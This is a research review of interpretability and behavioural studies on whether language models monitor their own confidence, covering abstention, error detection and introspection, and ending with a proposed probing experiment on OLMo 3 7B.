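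The model might work out its confidence at the end of the prompt, after reading the request, or it might form an estimate as soon as it has read the answer and retrieve it later. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by examining the hidden state at the line break after the answer. A language model can only use earlier text, so this state reflects the question and the answer but not the request.

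Kumaran and colleagues first tried steering Gemma with a direction computed from its hidden states. They took the average hidden state for 25 answers Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's later rating, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the last token of the prompt, where Gemma produces the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token just after the line break had no effect.

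They then tried patching on 200 questions where Gemma's confidence was high. When they replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, the confidence rating fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in layer 25 alone recovered about 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring the state at the next token recovered none.

Patching might work only because the restored state gives the model the answer again. In the swapping experiment, the researchers addressed this by inserting the line-break state from a question where Gemma's confidence was low into one where it was high. They chose pairs with questions and answers of similar length. Gemma's confidence rating fell, and swaps in the other direction raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence. The visible question and answer stayed the same,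 so the inserted state must have carried confidence from one question to the other.

To trace how the information reaches the rating, the researchers blocked attention between tokens in a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final token's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came six to eight layers earlier. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the final token.

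The information also travels by routes other than the line break. In the longer prompt, cutting the link between the line break and the final token made no difference, probably because the more than one hundred tokens between them can pass the information along. Half the ratings changed when no later token could read the last token of the answer, compared with 20% when only the line break could read it.

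The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Gemma, they held on mathematics problems and, less clearly, on exam questions. In Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral Small, patching and swapping at the line break still worked, but ablation had no effect. Probes could also read the model's confidence from the end of its written reasoning, which probably served as a backup source of this information.

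The experiment shows that Gemma evaluates an answer as it reads it, before being asked for its confidence. It is less direct evidence about what happens as Gemma writes, because Gemma was reading its answer in a new prompt. The paper argues that the hidden states are identical in both cases, but this is true only if all the preceding text is identical too. Unlike the new prompt, the one that produced the answers began with the confidence instructions.

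### What the stored state adds to token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma's stated confidence simply reflects how probable each token of its answer was. They predicted its confidence ratings from six summaries of the token probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the hidden state at the line break raised this to about 48%.

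The paper's appendix shows that the 38% reported for the stored state is its gain over token probabilities, although the main text gives it as the share that the stored state explains. The total for the stored state alone depends on how the probe is fitted, and was about 75% in a separate analysis with a differently tuned probe.

The stored state contains more than token probability, but the extra information does not make the rating better at predicting correctness. The average token probability of an answer predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the stated confidence. Some of the extra information may be the model's own judgment of whether the answer is right, which Lu found can be wrong. The study also didn't test whether another model reading the same answers would store the same confidence, so the information may not be private to Gemma.

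### Choosing whether to answer

A model could also use its confidence to decide what to do. Psychologists test this in animals, which can't report how sure they are, by letting them decline a test. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) adapts this method to language models. In one of its games, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, so it does best by passing the questions it would get wrong. Recent frontier models showed some ability to do this, but it was coarse and varied with the setting.

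Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, combined an opt-out test with steering. They turned 1,000 difficult factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and ran the experiment in four phases:

1. The models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, corrected for overconfidence by a temperature adjustment, and separately asked for a confidence rating.
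2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.
3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence as it made this choice.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%.

In the second phase, OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it answered, compared with 63.7% of all questions when it had to answer. It abstained more often on questions where it had been less confident in the first phase.

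A model might instead abstain because a question looks hard, so the researchers included three controls. The first was how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. The others were how closely Wikipedia text matched the question and a text encoder's summary of the question's wording. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any of these. The wording control was fairly weak because it kept only 23% of the variation in the encoder's output. The researchers also didn't check whether another model's confidence would have predicted GPT-4o's choices equally well.

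Steering had a large effect on how often Gemma abstained. Without it, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

However, the extra abstentions were only weakly related to correctness. Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions under the strongest low-confidence steering and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest high-confidence steering, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If steering changed only whether Gemma answered, and not which option it preferred, then about 51% of the answers it gave only under high-confidence steering were right.

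This fits the probe results at the steered position, the last token before the answer. Probes predicted the model's confidence reasonably well, but predicted whether its answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59. Once the researchers accounted for the two measures of confidence, the correctness probe no longer helped predict abstention.

In the fourth phase, all the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but most followed the instruction only loosely. A model that is 80% confident should switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passes 80%. DeepSeek's model was close, switching at about 76%. Qwen switched at 67%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%, so these three were too cautious at that level of confidence.

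How often Gemma abstained also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. A model may therefore have a usable confidence signal but apply it only when the prompt is worded in the right way.

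In all four models, the confidence ratings from the first phase also helped predict abstention, beyond what the option probabilities could explain. This was true even though the ratings were worse than the probabilities at predicting correctness, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75.

### Why the token before the answer matters in one task

Steering the last token before the answer changed how often Gemma abstained. In the study of confidence ratings, steering, patching and ablating the token in the same position had no effect. The results differ because the model has processed different text by that point and has to produce different output next.

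In the abstention test, this token directly produces the choice between answering and abstaining. By this point the model has read the four answer options and can compare them. Probes applied at the end of the question, before the options appeared, found no sign of the model's later confidence.

The questions in the rating study were open, so the text contained no candidate answer up to the token just before the answer. The answer was also already fixed in the prompt, so changing the hidden state at that token couldn't change the answer. The line break came after the answer, so its hidden state could draw directly on the answer. The hidden state at the token before the answer explained about 20% of the variance in the later rating, but Gemma didn't seem to use this information.

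Probes that read a hidden state at the end of an open question, such as those of Ashuach and colleagues, may predict a model's errors from information that has little effect on how the model rates its answer.

### Detecting errors after answering

A model that evaluates its answers after giving them should be able to reject some of its mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer with Y or N, and then answered again. It got 75.5% right on the first attempt.

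Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Roughly five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. About 82% of the answers it endorsed were right, only slightly more than the 75.5% for all answers, so its endorsements were much less informative than its rejections. This bias towards yes is a milder form of the misplaced threshold that made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES to everything.

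Token probabilities did not help predict which of its own wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Gemma's stated confidence scored 0.74. A probe at the line break after the answer, before Gemma had read the request for a verdict, scored between 0.89 and 0.96 in different analyses. The probe's scores measure how well it predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well it predicts whether the answer is right.

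Gemma's verdict on its first answer influenced whether it changed that answer. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. Accuracy rose to 79.2% on the second attempt. About a third of the wrong answers it changed became right, whether or not Gemma had first rejected them, and neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which ones. The line-break probe predicted this slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61 on 856 cases. The same test on Qwen 2.5 7B gave 0.77.

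The researchers also gave Gemma wrong answers that it had not written. It rejected even the plausible ones more reliably than its own mistakes. This suggests that Gemma checks how well an answer fits the question, whoever wrote it, rather than how it produced the answer. Its own mistakes are probably harder to reject because they are the wrong answers it rates as most plausible.

To test whether the state at the line break matters for these verdicts, Kumaran and colleagues again replaced the answer's tokens with averages. Sensitivity to errors, measured by d′, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line-break state in layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. But ablating that state alone, with the rest of the prompt intact, had no effect. Ablating the answer's last token seriously impaired error detection, and ablating both impaired it further in the middle layers. Gemma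 therefore seems to keep the same information at both the line break and the answer's last token.

This is weaker evidence than the swapping experiment on confidence ratings. Because the answer's tokens were replaced, the restored state may be the only record of the answer. Gemma could then evaluate the answer when asked for its verdict, without using any earlier assessment.

### Small models that always report high confidence

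Many small models state a confidence level that carries almost no information about whether they are right. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions and found that it stated close to the maximum confidence on 97.7% of them. It got 57.2% right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, while the entropy of its first output token scored 0.701. Probes on its hidden states scored from 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and position. Much of the information about correctness was therefore available inside the model but missing from its stated confidence.

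Cacioli tried to close this gap with a preregistered training procedure. The model answered another 2,000 questions ten times each, and was then trained to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the procedure used only the 1,107 questions where its most common answer was right, which removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. After training, the model stated near-maximal confidence even more often, and the AUROC fell to 0.509.

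An unplanned second attempt used all 2,000 questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the confidence targets among the questions, the AUROC stayed at chance, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format. The model now nearly always gave a confidence of either 95% or 5%. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time at 95% confidence and 22.3% at 5%. Its confidence was informative but far too extreme, with a calibration error of about 0.18.

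The training also reduced accuracy on trivia by 7.5 percentage points, so it changed the model's answers as well as its confidence. The training may not have connected the model's reports to the signal that the probes detected. Because the targets came from an answer key, the model could have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, as an outside observer could. On MMLU exam questions, which were not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

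### Circuits that inflate stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make it state high confidence in wrong answers. They studied two models with three billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers replaced it with the correct one in a copy of the conversation and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of giving a high rating rather than a low one.

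Inserting the correct answer often made the model less confident. The researchers selected these cases and traced most of the effect to a small set of connections inside the model, mainly in the middle and late layers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 1% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers.

A control experiment on Qwen2.5-3B tested what these connections respond to. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect", when he was a politician. Replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowered its confidence by 8.5 on a scale based on its output scores. Another wording of the correct answer lowered it by 8.2, a plausible wrong answer such as "priest" by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase of similar length such as "board game" by 8.7. The model was more confident in its own answer than in any replacement, and it made little difference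 whether the replacement was right. The cases were selected because the correct answer lowered confidence, so they don't show how the model behaves in general. But they show that part of the mechanism behind stated confidence can depend on whether an answer is the model's own, and very little on whether it is true.

Zhao and colleagues then weakened the ten most important components while the models rated their confidence. On a set of questions about people, places and works, Qwen's calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 and Llama's from 0.57 to 0.02. Platt scaling, which adjusts the stated numbers instead, worked as well for Llama, reducing its error to 0.008.

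The study doesn't report AUROC, but stronger steering probably made Llama's confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers increased the steering from 0.5 to 0.6, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but its Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same at both settings, so the worse Brier score most likely comes from this change in confidence.

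### Whether steering changes an assessment or only the report

These circuits also best illustrate a general objection to steering. If researchers can raise or lower a model's stated confidence through components that are largely unaffected by whether its answer is correct, a change in the report doesn't prove that any underlying assessment has changed, because steering might only make the model more likely to say "Almost certain".

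Swapping hidden states at the line break probably did not push the confidence ratings directly towards particular words, because the model had not yet processed the list of confidence levels. The swapped-in states came from ordinary questions, and each rating shifted towards the model's confidence on the question that supplied the state. The line-break state therefore seems to carry information that normally feeds into the rating. This information could still reflect the model's commitment to its answer rather than an estimate of whether the answer is right.

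The objection is stronger against the abstention experiment. To build the steering direction, Kumaran and colleagues compared questions where Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions where this preference was weak. The direction may therefore represent a general willingness to answer. Suppose that a model answers when its confidence C is above a threshold T, and that steering adds a fixed amount k to its confidence. The model then answers when:

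C + k > T, which is the same as C > T − k

Raising the model's confidence by a fixed amount has the same effect on its choices as lowering its threshold by that amount, so we can't tell from the abstention rate which of the two has changed.

The researchers tried to separate these explanations with a statistical analysis, which attributed 67% of steering's effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the rule for abstaining. But they measured the change in confidence as a shift in probability from the abstain option to the four answers. Gemma chooses whichever option has the highest probability, so this measure is very close to the choice it is supposed to explain.

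Swapping states would be a better test here too. The inserted state could come from a question where Gemma was unsure, taken before it had the option to abstain. That state could not include a preference for abstaining that arises only when the option is offered. If inserting it made Gemma abstain more often on a question it would normally answer, there would be a much stronger case that Gemma's choices depend on confidence.

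## When using such a signal counts as self-monitoring

Suppose a swapping experiment did show that Gemma abstains because its confidence is low. Whether to call this self-monitoring would still be an open question. Any program's output depends on its internal states, and a spam filter that marks a message as doubtful when its score is near the threshold doesn't obviously monitor itself. Three standards cover most of the disagreement about what more it takes:

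- **Guidance.** A signal in the model's processing varies with how likely that processing is to fail, and the model's reports or choices depend on the signal.
- **Privileged access.** The signal carries information about the model that an outsider could not get as cheaply.
- **Second-order evaluation.** The signal comes from a second process that evaluates the first.

Each standard is harder to establish than the one before, but a system can meet a later one without meeting an earlier one. For example, a separate checking process that relied only on how famous the people in a question are would be second-order but would not have privileged access.

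The test for self-monitoring must account for computation because anyone with the weights can recompute a model's hidden states. In 2025 Song and others therefore proposed that a self-report must be more reliable than any third-party process that uses the same amount of computation or less. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) requires both privileged access and second-order computation for introspection.

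Whether a model has privileged access can depend on what the outsider is allowed to see. In an experiment that Singh's group describe as the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, Plunkett and others (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between products on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with random weights for five attributes. The weights never appeared in the training data. When asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Without this training, the correlations were near zero. An outsider who sees only the question cannot guess the random weights, so the trained models have privileged access compared with that outsider. But an outsider who saw many of their choices could estimate the weights, which is how the researchers measured them.

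### Four hard cases

A sentiment model uses its own hidden states to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Singh and colleagues point out that nobody takes this as introspection, because the states are about the review. The classifier also fails the guidance standard, since a strongly positive state doesn't mean its processing is likely to fail. It would meet that standard if it abstained on reviews that scored close to the boundary. It might still lack privileged access, because these could be the reviews any reader would find mixed.

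Another example is a model that is confident whenever a question names someone familiar. Its familiarity with the person guides its reports and predicts its errors, so it meets the guidance standard. It has privileged access only if its familiarity reflects how much this particular model has learned about the person, and not just the person's fame, which an outsider could estimate from Wikipedia page views.

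When a researcher attaches a probe to a model, the probe may predict errors very well from information that no outsider has, but the researcher, not the model, uses those predictions. If the researcher adds software that withholds doubtful answers, the model and software together meet the guidance standard, although the model alone does not.

In the last case, a person cannot recall the capital of Australia but is sure they would recognize it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. The feeling guides behavior, because the person keeps searching their memory instead of giving up. Whether it meets the other two standards depends on what produces it.

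### First-order and second-order confidence

First-order confidence comes directly from the process that produced the answer, and second-order confidence comes from a separate evaluation of that answer. Fleming and Daw put both into one mathematical framework in 2017.

The theory of statistical decision confidence described earlier is first-order, because the same noisy evidence determines both the choice and the confidence. With two options, this confidence cannot fall below 50%, because evidence favoring the other option would have changed the choice.

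In a second-order model, the person chooses on the basis of one noisy sample and judges the choice using another:

X_choice = Δ + ε₁

X_confidence = Δ + ε₂

The confidence is then P(choice is correct | X_confidence, choice). Suppose Δ is +1 when A is correct and −1 when B is, that both are equally likely, and that the two noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. The choice is then right 84% of the time, so if the person chooses A, the odds that A is correct start at 5.3 to 1. If X_confidence is −1.5, it favors B by a factor of e³, or about 20. This lowers the odds to about 0.26 to 1, a confidence of 21%. The person now thinks they have probably made a mistake, without looking at the question again. If the two noise terms are identical, the second sample adds no information and the model becomes first-order.

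Gemma's verdicts on its own trivia answers look second-order in this sense, but rejecting some of those answers is not enough to prove that they are. On an open question, the most likely of many candidate answers may have a probability of only 20%, so even first-order confidence can be low. The stronger evidence is that token probabilities did not predict which of its wrong answers Gemma would reject, while the state it stored after the answer did. The verdict therefore seems to draw on more than the probability of the answer's text.

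However, Gemma was apparently checking whether an answer fits the question, regardless of who wrote it. That is a second evaluation, but not necessarily an evaluation of its own processing, which Singh and colleagues require. They look for a state whose content is about another state or process, such as "my answer was a guess". Reading a hidden state is not enough, because every layer of a language model takes earlier hidden states as input. They compare the distinction between reading a state and representing it to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective one, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

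We can't tell from accurate reports alone whether a model has such states. If altering a model's activations makes its hidden states unusually large, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden states exceed a certain size. The report could be right every time, even though the rule detects only size. Singh's group suggest looking for a state that generalises across different kinds of abnormality, that later processing uses for purposes such as hedging, and that researchers can separate from the cue that triggers it.

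For confidence, this would mean a state that responds to both forgotten facts and arithmetic slips, affects ratings as well as abstention, and is low when an answer is wrong, even if everything in the question is familiar. The Chicago answer is a good test of the last condition.

### Feelings of knowing rest on cues

Research on memory suggests that human feelings of knowing are not a clear case of looking inward. In 1997 the psychologist Asher Koriat proposed that people judge their own learning from cues. Singh and colleagues cite this work as a warning that apparent insight into memory can come from cues such as familiarity, without access to the memory itself. For example, someone who has often heard about Australia may feel sure they know its capital but wrongly answer "Sydney".

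These feelings are still useful, because people tend to know more about what is familiar to them. Psychologists study them as metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. So relying on familiarity can't by itself disqualify a model from self-monitoring, since the same rule would disqualify much of human self-monitoring.

Whether using a cue counts as self-monitoring depends on what information the cue reflects. A person's sense of familiarity comes from what they have read and heard, so it can reflect gaps that other people would not expect. But other people can also predict much of what a person finds familiar, and a friend could guess fairly well which capitals you know. A model's use of an internal signal likewise counts as self-monitoring to the extent that it helps the model judge what it knows better than an outsider could.

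Singh and colleagues treat reliance on cues as a reason for doubt because they are asking whether models have a dedicated ability to inspect their hidden states, beyond ordinary processing. A cue that predicts errors could support weak calibration without any such ability.

### Predicting labels drawn from a model's own states

If a model can read its own hidden states, it should be able to report on a property that researchers compute from them. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They recorded a model's hidden states as it read short first-person descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". They then gave each sentence one of two labels, based on where its hidden state fell along a chosen direction. The model saw a series of these labelled sentences in its prompt and had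 to label a new one.

The models often succeeded. They did better with more examples, and when the direction had a clear meaning or accounted for more of the variation in the hidden states. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

But a model may also be able to predict the labels from the text alone, for instance if the direction mostly separates kind acts from cruel ones. Singh and colleagues ran two controls on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. In the first, they shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the direction, so that it no longer matched any obvious meaning. The direction was still a well-defined property of the hidden states, and a model that could read those states might have learned it. But accuracy dropped almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

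The second control used the directions along which the hidden states vary most, which researchers can find without labels. Singh's group trained a linear classifier on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the model processes it in context. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the models did from the same number of examples. This also suggests why Li's group found that meaningful directions were easier to report, since a reader can recover meaning from the text.

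Failure on an arbitrary direction is weaker evidence, because a model may have no use for that direction and still be able to report on a state that matters to its behavior, such as its confidence. Singh and colleagues claim only that success in this test does not require privileged access, and the controls show this.

Singh's group also re-examined a test that is closer to confidence. Steinmetz Yalon and others (2026) gave models false evidence against facts they knew, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the hidden states favored the known fact and the false claim, divided each measurement into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from 30 labelled examples. Singh's group trained classifiers on only the embeddings of two names from the prompt.

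| Accuracy in predicting the level | Llama-3-70B, known fact | Llama-3-70B, false claim | Gemma-3-27B, known fact | Gemma-3-27B, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier that sees "France" and "Rome" | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier that sees "Paris" and "Rome" | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, which could learn from half of the 900 examples, while the models saw 30. But it shows that a classifier given just two names can predict how strongly a model holds a fact about as well as the model can report it. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers use how common each name is, which would make this another case of trusting familiar names.

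However, the classifiers still use some information from the tested model, because their inputs are embeddings that it learned in training. These embeddings may reflect how often each name appeared in the model's training data. A classifier that used another model's embeddings would be a stricter control.

### Injected concepts and odd inputs

Researchers can guarantee privileged access by changing a model's hidden states directly, because nothing in the text then reveals the change. Jack Lindsey did this with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials, he added a vector that represented a concept, such as text in capital letters. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The production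 models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without the model first reading its own output. The model must also represent that it is in that state. This last condition corresponds closely to second-order evaluation, and Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't directly show that it is met.

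Singh and colleagues object that an injected state is also unusual, so a model that detects anything odd will answer correctly in Lindsey's main test, whatever the cause. They therefore added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could report only an injection or nothing unusual, but they also reported injections in many of the new trials. When the researchers added a third option, a manipulation of the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

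The Claude models may be better at this. In another of Lindsey's experiments, they could copy a sentence and also name a concept Lindsey had injected over the same words, so they did not simply confuse the two. Outside researchers can't run the injection tests on those models.

A model may not need to distinguish an altered state from an odd input to be weakly calibrated. A hard question is itself a kind of odd input, so becoming less confident whenever its processing is unusual could be enough. The objection therefore weakens claims of introspective awareness more than it weakens the hypothesis of partial self-monitoring. But if an outside observer could detect the odd inputs just as well, the model's sensitivity to them would not count as privileged access.

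Attempts to reproduce the injection experiments have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success by Lindsey's criteria, because injections strong enough for the model to name the concept also made its text incoherent. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated several of the experiments on a wide range of models in December 2026 and called the results "fairly messy". Other factors could explain much of what looked like introspection. Shiller concludes that researchers with access to the strongest closed models now have to show that those models are different.

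*Introspection or entropy?* reports that injecting a concept into open models also makes them more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. A model might therefore report an injected thought only because the injection made it more likely to say yes. The same bias could distort steering experiments on confidence. Researchers can check for it by asking unrelated yes-or-no questions under the same steering. They can also ask the model where a change occurred, as a comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* proposes, because a bias towards yes doesn't help a model choose one sentence out of five.

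### The dispute over lightweight introspection

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about introspection even in people. Some consider it closely related to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion (Quanta Magazine, *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, 2026). Some philosophers have tried to avoid this dispute with a "lightweight" account. Kammerer and Frankish define introspection as a process in which a system represents its own current mental states in a form it can use to control its behavior. This definition is close to the guidance standard and doesn't require consciousness.

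Comsa and Shanahan applied a similar account to language models in 2025. They asked a model to write some text and then estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The model sometimes got it right by reasoning about how predictable or surprising its writing was.

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, raises three objections to calling this introspection. The first is that introspection takes time and needs a persisting subject, whereas a chatbot's continuity consists mainly of a written record that it rereads at each step. This objection matters little for confidence in a single answer, which may need only one run of the model. Zakharova accepts that some people will think a momentary subject could introspect, and so does not rely on this objection.

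The next objection is that a model's report about itself may rest on evidence that doesn't single out its own state. If I feel hungry, I can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is me. But a model that estimates its temperature from a paragraph it wrote could do the same with another model's paragraph. Similarly, a person who rereads something they wrote and decides they must have been anxious could draw the same conclusion about another writer. This objection applies to some expressions of confidence. A model that judges its finished answer as it would judge anyone else's is using public evidence, even if its verdict is correct.

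Zakharova's last objection is that the lightweight account counts too much as introspection. A smart heating system monitors its own temperatures, adjusts itself and sends reports to a phone, but nobody thinks it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish can reply that temperatures are not mental states. Zakharova answers that their definition doesn't require a system to represent its states *as* mental, so the process could be identical whether the states are mental or not. If a network of thermostats happened to track a person's moods, that person could "introspect" by checking the display. A probe attached to a language model raises the same difficulty.

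This is a good argument against equating guidance with introspection, but not against self-monitoring, Zakharova's term for what such systems do. A hypothesis about weak calibration is compatible with this distinction and does not need to address introspection.

### Confidence in one answer and knowledge of overall ability

A model might monitor single answers but estimate its overall ability poorly. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* finds growing evidence since early 2024 that frontier models can use their confidence in particular answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* finds that all the models tested were overconfident about which tasks they would complete, although most predicted their successes better than chance. Several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

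Models can also underestimate their overall capabilities, as recent frontier models did in quick experiments reported in *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on an index of general capability. Without a system prompt, the models also didn't know which version they were. Their estimates barely changed when they were given web access and could run code to test themselves. Most of that small change came from discovering how recent their training data was and inferring that they must be newer models.

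Variengien suggests that models base their picture of themselves more on training text about earlier AI systems than on evidence from their own behavior. That picture would be a stored description, which might be accurate or out of date but need not be connected to what the model is doing at the moment. *Introspection in LLMs* proposes a definition that excludes such cases by requiring a representation that the system forms at the time and that is causally tied to the state it describes. The models in Plunkett's experiment may also fail this test, because training could have stored facts about their preferences that they later retrieved.

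A model uses both kinds of self-knowledge when it turns a signal into a probability. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time but estimates its accuracy at only 50%, and it detects a signal that is twice as common with its right answers as with its wrong ones. The correct calculation starts from odds of 4 to 1, doubles them to 8 to 1, and gives 89%. The model starts from even odds, doubles them to 2 to 1, and gets 67%. If the signal were half as common with right answers as with wrong ones, the correct figure would be 67%, and the model would get 33%. The model ranks its answers as well as the correct calculation does, but it is underconfident by 22 to 33 percentage points. A model can thus monitor single answers and still be badly calibrated because it is wrong about its overall ability.

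### What "partial" should mean

*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) tested injected concepts on Llama 3.1 8B and uses the term "partial introspection" for when a model detects how strong a disturbance is without identifying its source. For confidence, the relevant limits are which tasks the signal covers and how much it adds to what an outsider could predict.

A model partially monitors itself on a certain kind of question if the same signal meets three conditions. The signal varies with the model's chance of being right, changing it changes what the model reports or chooses, and it predicts the model's errors better than an equally capable outsider who reads the same text. The second condition, guidance, must be fully met, but the third, privileged access, is a matter of degree. The signal's advantage over the outsider may be small, as it is in the measurements so far, and it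 may exist for factual questions but not for mathematics.

This definition does not require second-order evaluation. A first-order signal can support weak calibration, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge they have no direct test for second-order computation. Requiring second-order evaluation would make the hypothesis very hard to test and would exclude some ordinary human judgements of confidence.

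The same signal has to meet all the conditions, because a model could meet them with different signals without monitoring itself. For example, its hidden states might contain private information about whether it has stored a fact, while its stated confidence depends only on how famous the subject is. A probe would find the private information, and steering the model's representation of the subject's fame would change its stated confidence. Both experiments would succeed even though the model didn't use the private information to set its confidence.

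## A probing experiment that could decide between the explanations

The studies above test the three conditions for partial self-monitoring separately and mostly on different models. Gemma-2-9B may carry private information about its errors and Gemma 3 27B may use a stored confidence signal, but nobody knows whether either model does both with the same signal. The proposed experiment would run all the tests on one model and one set of questions.

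### Models and questions

OLMo 3 7B would be a good model to test. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the base model with its training data, intermediate checkpoints and several post-trained versions (*Olmo 3*, 2025). *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints starting at step 0, when the weights are still random, so researchers could also run the probe on an untrained network.

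After the main pretraining, the developers trained the base model on another 100 billion tokens, which deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces. The last checkpoint before that stage is therefore a better test than the finished base model of whether ordinary text produces the signal.

The outside observer could be Apertus 1.5 8B, a model of similar size. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an equally open release, with a base model, a checkpoint from each post-training stage and all the training data. Researchers could therefore count how often each model's training text mentions the subject of a question. If the signal reflects what OLMo has stored, it should be stronger on subjects that are more common in OLMo's data than in Apertus's.

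The experiment would use factual questions with short answers and mathematical questions with exact answers. The mathematical questions need a high token limit. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 60.6% of answers to primary-school problems were counted as correct when the limit was 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers the model completed were correct. Many of the answers first counted as errors had simply been cut off by the limit, so unfinished answers should be counted separately from wrong ones.

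OLMo would answer each question twenty times, which would provide its success rate, its output consistency, and right and wrong attempts at the same question. The researchers would record hidden states at the end of the question and at the line break after the answer, where Gemma stored its confidence. For mathematics, they would also record hidden states early in the reasoning, before OLMo states an answer.

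### Fitting the predictors

The researchers would choose layers, positions and settings on pilot questions that they never use again, and publish the full analysis plan before collecting the main data. The plan has to cover even small details. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* fixed its analysis code in advance, but the split into cross-validation folds still depended on how the computer broke ties. Across 31 random ways of breaking the ties, the 95% interval for the main gain excluded zero in 16 and included it in 15.

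They would then train three predictors of whether OLMo's answer is right:

- **The self-probe** reads OLMo's hidden states.
- **The outsider** combines features of the question, a fine-tuned language model that reads the visible text, and Apertus's hidden states for the same text.
- **The output baseline** uses OLMo's token probabilities and output consistency.

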